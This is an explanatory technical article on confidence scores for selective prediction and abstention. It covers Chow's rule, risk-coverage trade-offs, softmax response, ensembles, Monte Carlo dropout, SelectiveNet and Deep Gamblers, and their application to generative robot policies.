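# Confidence scores for abstention, from deep classifiers to generative robot policies

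## What does it mean for a model to abstain?

Selective prediction, also called "classification with a reject option" or "learning with abstention", is prediction with the option to abstain. A selective model gives each answer a confidence score and withholds the answer if the score is below a threshold. For example, a diagnostic model can pass an unclear scan to a radiologist, which does less harm than guessing. The idea goes back to 1957, when C. K. Chow published a decision rule for character-recognition machines.

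Most of the theory concerns classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. Five ways of getting a confidence score have become standard for deep image classifiers: softmax response, ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers. A robot policy that generates movements has no list of labels, but few parts of the theory depend on labels.

### A predictor and a gate

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write a selective classifier as a pair $(f, g)$. The predictor $f$ is an ordinary classifier. The gate $g$ outputs 1 or 0 for each input $x$. When the gate outputs 1, the pair answers with the label $f(x)$, and when it outputs 0, the pair withholds that label.

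The gate usually compares a confidence score $\kappa(x)$ with a threshold $\theta$, with $g(x) = 1$ whenever $\kappa(x) \geq \theta$. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), like some other work, uses an uncertainty score and accepts low values instead, which only reverses the inequality.

Two numbers describe how such a pair performs. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those. With a loss $\ell$ that equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one,

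$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}.$$

If a model answers $C$ of $N$ test cases correctly and $E$ incorrectly, its coverage is $(C+E)/N$ and its selective risk is $E/(C+E)$, the form that *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses. A model that always abstains has zero coverage, and its selective risk is undefined because $C+E$ is zero.

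Suppose a classifier labels ten images, here in order of confidence:

| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

Different thresholds then give different trades:

| Threshold | Coverage | Errors among answers | Selective risk | Risk with a perfect ordering |
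|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 80% | 2 of 8 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 1 of 7 | 14% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 30% | 0 of 3 | 0% | 0% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, showing every trade-off between the two that a score allows. Risk can rise as coverage falls. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 rejects two right answers and no wrong ones, because the remaining mistake has a score of 0.90. The risk therefore rises from 14% to 20%.

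The last column is a benchmark that Rabanser and Papernot (2025) use to judge real scores in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* The benchmark is an oracle that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If the classifier's accuracy on all cases is $a$, the oracle has 100% accuracy at any coverage up to $a$, and accuracy $a/c$ at a higher coverage $c$. In the example $a$ is 0.7, so at 80% coverage even the oracle accepts one error. We shouldn't expect a real score to match the oracle at every coverage, because some inputs are ambiguous and no score can predict how they will turn out.

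Real classifiers can still gain a lot from abstaining. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a network that mislabeled about 6.5% of the images when it had to label every one. When it abstained on images whose largest class probability fell below a threshold, it labeled 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong.

### Chow's rule

Where should the threshold sit? Chow's answer was to put a price on each outcome. A right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and abstaining costs some fixed amount $c$. If the likeliest label has probability $p$ of being right, answering costs $1 - p$ on average. Abstaining is cheaper whenever $1 - p$ exceeds $c$, so the rule is to reject when

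$$\max_y\, p(y \mid x) \leq 1 - c.$$

At exact equality, the two options have the same expected cost. With $c = 0.2$, the classifier should answer only when its best label is more than 80% likely to be right. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) use this case in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* to point out that the rule requires less knowledge than its formula suggests. The classifier needs to know only whether the true probability is above 0.8, so it doesn't have to distinguish 0.88 from 0.96.

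The general version of the rule uses expected loss instead of the largest class probability. Let $r(x)$ be the expected loss of the model's answer on input $x$. The model rejects an input when $r(x)$ exceeds the cost of rejecting. For a robot, $r(x)$ can be the probability that the attempt fails. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a cost $c(x)$ that varies from input to input. This suits robots well, because the cost of halting an arm depends on whether it is holding a full glass.

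An obvious objection to this formulation is that nobody knows the costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of pricing the disengagement of a car's autopilot, and they prefer to fix a tolerable error rate and answer as many cases as possible within it. One can also fix the coverage and minimize the risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that all three formulations can be solved by taking the best available predictor and putting a threshold on $r(x)$, if necessary with a coin toss for cases that land exactly on it. Only the position of the threshold differs. The remaining problem is to find a usable stand-in for $r(x)$, which no one observes directly.

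### Ranking is not calibration

A confidence score can be good in two quite separate ways. It can rank cases well, so that the answers with low scores really are the ones more likely to be wrong. Or it can be well calibrated, so that of all the answers with a score of 0.9, 90% are right. Formally, perfect calibration requires

$$\Pr(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{score} = t) = t \quad \text{for every } t.$$

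Neither property implies the other. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and reports 0.7 for every input is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for abstention because it gives no reason to withhold one answer rather than another. Halving every score for the ten images above ruins the calibration, leaving the top answer with a confidence of 0.495, but if the thresholds are halved too, the same images pass the gate. Franc and colleagues call a score "proper" if it puts inputs in the same order as $r(x)$, and they show that such a score is enough for an optimal gate.

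The standard measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random failure as more doubtful than a random success. The ten images contain 3 failures and 7 successes, which make 21 pairs of one failure and one success. The score ranks 16 of these pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A lot of work on confidence goes into calibration, but Rabanser and Papernot point out that recalibration that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change which cases are accepted at a given coverage. The most popular method, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which can reorder cases slightly. In their tests of three networks on CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes, temperature scaling improved calibration but barely changed the distance to the oracle. Averaging five separately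 trained networks, which does reorder cases, reduced that distance the most.

However, ranking suffices only if someone chooses the threshold using held-out cases with known outcomes. An engineer who instead takes a threshold of 0.8 from Chow's rule because $c = 0.2$ is assuming that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being correct, which is often untrue of deep networks. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two photographs that an image classifier mislabeled, one as a "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and the other as a "stone wall" with 88%. Using held-out cases doesn't solve every problem either. Rabanser and Papernot found that the more they corrupted the test images, the further their classifiers fell below the oracle, so abstention became worse at picking out the easy inputs. This matters for robots because the conditions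 they work in often change.

### Two sources of doubt

Hüllermeier and Waegeman use two examples to explain the usual division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real randomness or variety. Even someone who knows everything about a coin can offer only probabilities for whether it will land heads or tails. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. A person who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure, at fifty-fifty, whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would show that it means head.

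If a model has to answer regardless, the difference may not matter, because a fifty-fifty prediction is the same in either case. It starts to matter once the model can refuse, wait, or gather more information. It also matters for robots because human demonstrations vary in harmless ways. For example, one person may reach around a cup from the left and another from the right. A score that responds to any variety would stop the robot even though either path was fine.

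Textbooks define epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data reduces, and aleatoric uncertainty as the kind it does not. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects that no amount of the same sort of data can remove some ignorance, and that only data from a different source can. This objection seems right. For example, if a robot's camera has moved, ten thousand more demonstrations filmed from the old position may not help.

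### Robot policies that generate actions

A robot policy turns observations into motor commands. Many recent ones are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which start from a pretrained vision-language model and take in camera images, an instruction in plain language and the current state of the robot. In the notation of *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting when such policies fail, the output at time $t$ is an action chunk

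$$A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}],$$

a plan for the next $H$ steps. The robot carries out the first $H'$ of them, and then the policy replans from a fresh observation. With $H = 16$ and $H' = 8$, for instance, it plans sixteen steps, executes eight and looks again. One attempt at a task from start to end is a rollout, and it gets a single label, success or failure.

Tokenized policies generate actions as tokens, much as a language model generates text. OpenVLA divides the range of each component of a movement into bins and emits one token per component, one time step at a time ($H = 1$). Pi0-FAST represents a whole chunk of actions as frequency components, much as audio compression does, and emits those as tokens. In both policies, each token comes from a softmax distribution over the possible tokens, so probabilities are available for individual tokens but not for the task as a whole.

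Diffusion and flow policies generate actions without writing tokens. They start with random numbers in the shape of an action chunk, and a network refines them over several steps into a smooth movement. At each step, a diffusion policy estimates the noise and removes some of it, while a flow policy estimates a velocity and moves the numbers along it. Diffusion Policy, from 2023, popularized the approach in robotics and does not use a language model. pi0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, and SmolVLA, from Hugging Face, are VLAs that use flow matching. The final output is a list of continuous values with no probability attached.

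This division leaves out some policies. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts VLAs into five families, including hybrids and models that output continuous actions directly.

Much of the testing uses *LIBERO* (2023), a simulated manipulation benchmark designed for research on lifelong learning. VLA researchers mostly use its Spatial, Object, Goal and Long suites, which have ten tasks each. LIBERO-Plus perturbs those tasks in seven ways: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background and image noise. LIBERO-PRO changes the objects, their positions, the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings.

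The choice of benchmark version strongly affects studies of abstention. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that pi0, the predecessor of pi0.5, succeeded 94.2% of the time on the original tasks, but only 15.8% with altered camera viewpoints and 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. OpenVLA dropped from 76.5% to 1.1% under the camera changes. A good policy rarely fails on the original benchmark, so a confidence score has few failures to catch. On the perturbed versions, failures are so common that a gate that rejected everything would often be right.

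### Why the policy always acts

Neither token-based policies nor diffusion and flow policies have a built-in way to abstain. In a token-based policy, the softmax probabilities sum to one over the available tokens, so the policy always produces a token, which the decoder turns into a movement. A diffusion or flow policy always finishes its sampling steps with an action, however strange the scene. Ordinary demonstrations don't teach either kind to abstain, because they show people doing tasks and contain no examples of a person correctly choosing not to act.

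A robot policy can keep acting when the object it was told to pick up is missing or the instruction is meaningless. Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene and told a policy to pick it up, and the arm reached for the usual spot and grasped at the air. When they left the bottle in place but replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm followed nearly the same path as before and picked up the dressing.

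Policy learning outside robotics has the same gap. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) study policies that assign treatments to patients and criticize existing algorithms for forcing a decision when the evidence is weak. They add an abstain symbol to the possible outputs, with a small reward for using it. For robots, a separate failure detector is more common. In *SAFE*, the detector computes a failure score during the rollout, and if the score passes a threshold, the robot aborts the task or a human takes over.

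This fits the pair $(f, g)$ fairly well, with the policy as $f$ and the detector as $g$. The natural unit is the rollout, so coverage is the share of rollouts with no alarm, and selective risk is the failure rate among those. A classifier's gate makes one comparison per image, but a detector can make one each time the policy replans, so in a rollout of fifty chunks there are fifty chances for a false alarm. A policy with no gate has 100% coverage, and its selective risk is its failure rate. For recent VLAs on unfamiliar tasks, that rate is between 40% and 70%, going by the success rates that *SAFE* cites.

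## How do softmax response, ensembles and dropout score a classifier?

The three simplest scores for image classifiers do not change the training objective and are computed from the trained network's outputs. Softmax response uses one pass through one network, a deep ensemble uses several networks, and Monte Carlo dropout uses several passes through the same network.

### Softmax response

The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to one, and softmax response is the largest of them:

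$$p_j(x) = \frac{e^{z_j(x)}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k(x)}}, \qquad \kappa(x) = \max_j\, p_j(x).$$

Logits of 4, 2 and 1, for example, give a score of 0.84. The idea is older than deep learning. Geifman and El-Yaniv trace it to papers from 1995 and 2000 and call it neural-network folklore.

The softmax response looks like a probability, but it can be far too high for inputs that are unlike the training data. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and output zero for negative ones, so the whole network is piecewise linear. As an input moves away from the training data in one direction, it eventually enters a region where every logit is a linear function of the distance. Unless the top two logits grow at exactly the same rate, the gap between them widens without limit and the softmax response approaches 1. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a score of 0.88 and a gap of 20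 gives 0.999999998, whether or not the input resembles the training data. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) reports that even a minimal Bayesian treatment of the last layer, which replaces its fixed weights with a probability distribution, reduces this overconfidence.

Overconfidence can also arise close to the data. Rabanser trained a linear classifier on two clouds of 1,000 points each, then repeated this with the clouds closer together. When they began to overlap, the classifier still gave high scores to most of the plane and low scores only to a narrow band, even though the boundary between the classes moved abruptly from one training step to the next. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), however, a classifier of brain scans was slightly underconfident, probably because its training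 used label smoothing, which sets the target for the right class a little below 1.

Softmax response can work despite overconfidence because a gate depends only on the order of the scores, and overconfidence that merely stretches the scale leaves that order intact. On ordinary test images, many errors also occur where two classes compete, so the top logits are close together and the score is lower. Geifman and El-Yaniv know of no rigorous explanation, but they give a suggestive example from a network that reads handwritten digits. The neurons that respond to an "8" responded much more strongly, on average, to real eights than to other digits that the network mistook for eights.

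This defense doesn't cover inputs far from the data. There, the growing logits stretch the scale but can also damage the ranking, by giving a strange input a higher confidence score than an ordinary one.

### Deep ensembles

Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell proposed deep ensembles in 2017. The recipe is to train $M$ networks on the same task from different random starting weights and average their probabilities:

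$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x).$$

All the members of an ensemble fit the training examples, but their predictions can differ on other inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg think the method works because separate training runs reach quite different solutions, with regions of high loss between them. Ensembles commonly have five members, and adding more brings diminishing returns.

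The largest entry of $\bar p$ can serve as a confidence score, just as for a single network. Entropy gives an uncertainty score that uses all the entries, $H[p] = -\sum_y p(y) \ln p(y)$. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) for an even bet between two classes. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

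$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H[p_m]}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

Expected entropy is the doubt that the members have individually, and the usual reading treats it as aleatoric. Mutual information is what remains, the extra doubt that comes from their disagreement, and the usual reading treats it as epistemic. Here are three ensembles of three members each, with two classes:

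| Members' probabilities for the first class | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.448 | 0.245 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.680 | 0.013 |

The average is 0.5 in every row, so its largest entry and its entropy can't distinguish the rows, but mutual information can. In the first row the members disagree, and more data might resolve the disagreement. In the second they agree that the classes are equally likely.

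In the last row, one member leans toward the first class and another toward the second, yet mutual information is almost zero because both lean only slightly. Gillis and Trappenberg describe this as a known way for the measure to underestimate epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out a more basic problem. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about the label from learning the model's parameters, which makes sense only if the parameters are random. Applying the formula to an ensemble treats five trained networks as draws from a probability distribution over networks. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites work in which estimates of epistemic uncertainty became nearly random once the data contained real ambiguity. The split is therefore best treated as a useful convention rather than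 a measurement of two separate quantities.

Total uncertainty is the natural score for a gate meant to catch errors, because a 50/50 prediction is wrong half the time whether or not the members agree. With two classes, the entropy of the averaged prediction and its largest probability rank inputs by confidence in the same order. Mutual information is better suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs, where disagreement between members is the warning sign.

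### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step, so that no unit relies too much on the others. Engineers normally turn it off after training. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on during prediction. Each pass then uses a different random set of units, so $T$ passes over one image give $T$ slightly different predictions. Their average replaces $\bar p$, and their spread indicates how uncertain the network is. The entropy formula above applies unchanged, with passes in place of members.

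The justification is Bayesian. Instead of committing to one set of weights $w$, a Bayesian averages over all of them, in proportion to how plausible the training data $\mathcal{D}$ makes each:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, \hat w_t).$$

Nobody can compute this integral for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout can be interpreted as fitting a crude approximation to $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$, in which each unit is independently kept or dropped at random. Each pass then samples one set of weights $\hat w_t$ from this approximation.

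This interpretation requires a network trained with dropout. Switching off units in a network trained without it also makes the predictions vary, but that variation shows how the network responds to missing units rather than how predictions differ across plausible alternative weights.

Dropout doesn't require training extra networks, but its predictions vary less than an ensemble's because every pass perturbs the same trained network. They therefore tend to understate epistemic uncertainty far from the training data, as Gillis and Trappenberg report. The dropout rate is also hard to choose because it controls both how strongly dropout regularizes the network during training and how much the predictions spread afterwards. Applying dropout only to the last layer takes even less computation but recovers only part of the benefit.

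The confidence score also depends on how the dropout passes are combined. In their 2017 experiments, Geifman and El-Yaniv applied dropout only in the last fully connected layer and used the variance of the top class's output as the uncertainty score. If every pass returns 0.5, that variance is zero, so a prediction with only a 50% probability gets the highest possible confidence. The entropy of the average output avoids this flaw because it is high in this case.

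### How well do the three scores work?

Geifman and El-Yaniv compared softmax response with Monte Carlo dropout on VGG-16, a 16-layer image network. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and used a pretrained version for ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes. The two methods' risk-coverage curves nearly coincided on both CIFAR sets, but softmax response was far better on ImageNet. At 60% coverage, its error rate was 10%, while dropout's was more than 20%. They don't explain the gap. The variance score may partly explain it, since with a thousand classes many images are ambiguous in just the way that variance fails to detect. They used only softmax response for the rest of the paper, including its method for guaranteeing a chosen error rate. A better classifier also increased coverage. At an error rate just under 10%, softmax response covered 60% of the ImageNet test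 images with VGG-16 and 65% with the newer ResNet-50.

In a later test on smaller datasets, however, dropout did slightly better than softmax response. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, fixed the error rate and measured coverage on CIFAR-10, on house numbers from street photographs (SVHN), and on pictures of cats and dogs. Dropout had higher coverage in all nine comparisons, but by at most 1.7 percentage points. At 1% error on CIFAR-10, coverage was 79.9% with dropout and 79.1% with softmax response. Their own score, which measures how often earlier checkpoints of the same network disagreed with its final label, reached 86.4%.

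The broadest comparison is by Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, who tested 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular ones. Monte Carlo dropout was not among them. They trained ensembles of ten networks and scored them in two ways, by entropy and by averaging the members' softmax responses. To make datasets comparable, they divided each method's selective risk by the error rate of always guessing the commonest class. Lower is better:

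| Method | Two classes, 99% coverage | Two classes, 70% coverage | More classes, 99% coverage | More classes, 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Ensemble, average softmax response | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |

The ensemble with averaged softmax responses had the best average rank at every coverage, but at each one, at least nine other methods were statistically indistinguishable from it. With only two classes, it was hardly better than a single network, and I would not train ten networks for that gain. The case for the ensemble is stronger with more classes, but still modest.

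When an ensemble averages softmax responses, each member contributes its own largest probability, whichever class that belongs to. If three members give one of two classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, they contribute 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, for a score of 0.77, although the averaged prediction gives each class 0.5. The entropy score reflects this conflict, which may be why it beat the averaged softmax response when Pugnana and colleagues tested the networks on images of random pixels, all of which a good gate should reject. With thresholds set for 70% to 99% coverage on normal images, the entropy score accepted 22% of the random images on average and the averaged softmax response accepted 35%, the two best results among the 16 methods tested. On ordinary images and tables, the order was reversed, and the entropy score was significantly worse than the leading methods at some coverages.

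These comparisons are now historical, since they mostly use older networks and small images. Work from 2025 and 2026 still tends to favor ensembles, with qualifications:

- *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a driving scene. An ensemble of four beat dropout with ten passes on most measures of selective classification. A compressed ensemble with a quarter of the parameters also did well.
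- *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared the methods on CIFAR-10, where the ensemble was 95.2% accurate and dropout 93.6%. At telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, their AUROCs were 0.92 and 0.88. On the most heavily corrupted images, both were only about 58% accurate.
- *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) set five networks against a single network with a specially designed output. The ensemble was marginally better at spotting its own errors, but clearly worse at recognizing house numbers as foreign.

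Dropout remains useful where training several networks takes too much compute. In the brain-scan study, deferring the 5% of cases with the highest dropout entropy left about 98% accuracy on the rest, while a confidence output that needed only one pass failed. Gillis and Trappenberg still call ensembles the de facto gold standard, but they note that the advantage shrinks once the individual networks are properly calibrated, and that much of it comes from using several times as much compute for training.

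### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

The average error rate can fall while the error rate for one group rises. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets in which a misleading clue usually goes with the right label. One involves detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

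To see what abstention does here, give each prediction a margin, equal to its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. A threshold $\tau$ removes every case with a margin between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of margins in a group, the accuracy on the remaining cases is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1 - F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}.$$

Suppose that the margins in three groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and different means:

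| Mean margin | Accuracy with no abstention | Accuracy with $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% |

The threshold removes the middle of each group's distribution and leaves the two tails. In the first group, nearly all the remaining predictions are confident and correct. In the last group, most are confident errors, so abstention lowers accuracy. The middle group improves but falls further behind the first. Jones and colleagues proved that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the normal, a group's accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if it starts at 50% or more, and falls steadily if it starts lower.

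Their experiments showed both patterns. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to identify hair color, and gender was the misleading clue. Accuracy in the worst group started below 50% and fell as the network abstained more. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, cutting coverage to half raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results to softmax response, so the problem isn't limited to one score.

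Abstention can also affect classes unevenly. Pugnana and colleagues tested 18 methods on seven two-class datasets in which one class was rare. At a target coverage of 70%, 11 of the methods rejected so many cases from the rare class that its share of the accepted cases was less than half its normal share.

Jones and colleagues had more success by changing the classifier than by relying on the gate. They trained networks to minimize the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss, which brought the groups' margins much closer together. Abstention then improved accuracy in the worst group as well as on average. However, this training needs a group label for every example, and a developer who hasn't noticed the misleading clue won't know which groups to label.

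## How do SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers learn to reject?

SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, both from 2019, make abstention part of training, unlike softmax response, ensembles and dropout. SelectiveNet gives the network a separate output that accepts or rejects each image, while Deep Gamblers adds an extra class for "no answer". Both made fewer errors than softmax response in their first tests, but later comparisons suggest that the rejection outputs themselves contributed little to the improvement.

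### SelectiveNet

*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) explains the idea with an exam of ten questions, each on a different topic, where students answer any five. Alice studies only the five easiest topics, while Bob studies all ten, so Alice will probably get the higher grade. Similarly, a network that has to label only 70% of its images might do better if its training concentrates on the images it will accept.

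The network has a shared body, which turns an image into features, and three heads, small output modules that use those features. The prediction head $f$ outputs class probabilities. The selection head $g$ outputs a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the confidence score. The auxiliary head $h$ also outputs class probabilities, but is used only during training.

For $m$ training images and a target coverage $c$, the prediction and selection heads share this loss:

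$$\mathcal{L}_{(f,g)} = \underbrace{\frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i)\, g(x_i)}{\hat\phi}}_{\text{selective risk } \hat r} + \lambda \max(0,\, c - \hat\phi)^2, \qquad \hat\phi = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i g(x_i).$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $\hat\phi$ is the average output of the gate, a smooth version of coverage. The second term penalizes accepting too few inputs, with $\lambda = 32$ in the experiments.

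Suppose four images have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0, and the target coverage is 0.75. With the gate at 1 for all four, the selective risk is their average loss, 0.6. Halving every gate value leaves the risk at 0.6, because the numerator and the coverage both halve, but coverage falls to 0.5 and the penalty rises to 2. Lowering only the last image's gate to 0.1 cuts the risk to 0.19, and coverage is still 0.775, so there is no penalty. Without the division by coverage, the network could reduce its loss by slightly lowering every gate value.

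The derivative of the selective risk gives the rule that the gate follows during training:

$$\frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial g(x_i)} = \frac{\ell_i - \hat r}{m \hat\phi}.$$

Gradient descent lowers the gate value for images whose loss is above the current selective risk and raises it for the rest. As the risk falls, more images have a loss above it, and without the coverage penalty the gate would come to reject all but the easiest.

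This rule is risky early in training, when the losses depend mostly on chance. An image that the network happens to get right gets a higher gate value, which gives it more weight in the loss, so the network fits it better still. An image with a bad start loses weight and may never recover. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that the network would then settle on the wrong subset of images before it had learned good basic features. The auxiliary head prevents this because its loss $\mathcal{L}_h$ counts every image equally, whatever the gate does. The full training loss is

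$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{(f,g)} + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_h,$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$, so the shared body always has to produce features that work for the whole training set.

The coverage penalty applies to training images, so coverage on new images can differ. A SelectiveNet trained for 70% coverage on CIFAR-10 accepted 77% of the test images at the default threshold of 0.5. One can correct this by running the network on held-out images and moving the threshold until the network accepts the desired share. This requires no labels, because coverage doesn't depend on whether the predictions are correct. With 5,000 held-out images, the true coverage is within about two percentage points of the target with 95% probability, according to a standard bound.

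A developer can change SelectiveNet's coverage somewhat by moving its threshold, which avoids the compute needed to train a separate network for every coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained networks for five target coverages and then set each one's threshold for the other four. At 70% coverage, the network trained for 70% had an error rate of 0.32%, compared with 0.51% for the one trained for 90%. At 80% coverage, the network trained for 90% had the lowest average error of the five, although the differences were within the noise.

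### Deep Gamblers

*Deep Gamblers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) treats classification as a horse race. A gambler divides money among $m$ horses and may keep some in reserve. The winning horse pays $o$ for each unit bet on it, the others pay nothing, and the reserve keeps its value. If the gambler bets a share $b_j$ on horse $j$, reserves $b_0$, and horse $j$ wins, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by $o b_j + b_0$. Over many races these factors multiply, so wealth grows fastest in the long run when the gambler maximizes the average logarithm of the factor.

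For a classifier, each image is a race, each class is a horse, and the reserve is an extra output in the softmax. Since $\log(o b_j + b_0)$ equals $\log(b_j + b_0/o)$ plus a constant, maximizing wealth is the same as minimizing

$$-\log\left(p_y + \frac{p_{\text{abstain}}}{o}\right),$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the right class. The reserve serves as the uncertainty score. Nothing else in the network changes, and because the loss contains no target coverage, one trained network can serve any coverage.

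Putting probability in the reserve rather than on a wrong class lowers the loss. A network that assigns 0.05 to the right class and 0.8 to a wrong one has a loss of $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.0. If it puts the 0.8 in reserve instead, with $o = 2$, the loss is $-\ln(0.05 + 0.4)$, or about 0.8. Hard images then affect the weights less, and Liu and colleagues think this lets the network learn more from the images it classifies with high confidence.

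How much should a gambler bet on a class whose true probability is $q$? If the gambler bets $b$ on it and reserves the rest, the factor is $1 + b(o-1)$ with probability $q$ and $1 - b$ otherwise. The average logarithm is

$$q \log\big(1 + b(o-1)\big) + (1-q)\log(1-b).$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{q(o-1)}{1 + b(o-1)} = \frac{1-q}{1-b} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b^* = \frac{qo - 1}{o - 1}.$$

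If $q$ is at or below $1/o$, the best bet is zero. With ten classes and $o = 2$, the model should bet 0.8 and reserve 0.2 when $q = 0.9$, and it should reserve everything when $q = 0.5$. A bet on a second class would help only if that class had a probability above $b_0/o$. When $o = 2$ and $q$ is above one half, $b_0/o$ equals $1 - q$, the total probability of the other nine classes, so no second class can exceed it.

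A higher payoff makes the model bolder. This table assumes that the other nine classes are equally likely:

| True probability of the best class | Bet with $o = 2$ | Reserve with $o = 2$ | Bet with $o = 6$ | Reserve with $o = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The payoff $o$ has to lie between 1 and the number of classes, $m$. Below 1, even a winning bet loses money, so the gambler should never bet. Above $m$, spreading the money evenly over all the horses guarantees a profit, so the gambler has no reason to hold any back. Even within this range, networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a payoff below 6.3 sometimes learned only to abstain. This may be because an untrained network with ten classes is right about a tenth of the time, while the formula requires a bet to be right more than half the time when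 $o = 2$. Liu and colleagues solved this by training with ordinary cross-entropy for the first 100 passes through the data before switching to the gambler's loss.

In theory, the extra class adds no information. Whenever the best strategy is to bet on one class, the ideal reserve is $o(1-q)/(o-1)$, a fixed multiple of $1-q$. If a network predicted the true probabilities, the reserve and the softmax response would therefore rank images in the same order, except that images it reserves completely would all tie. Liu and colleagues accept that one can calculate the ideal reserve from a predicted probability without special training, but they argue that the benefit of their loss lies in the features the network learns.

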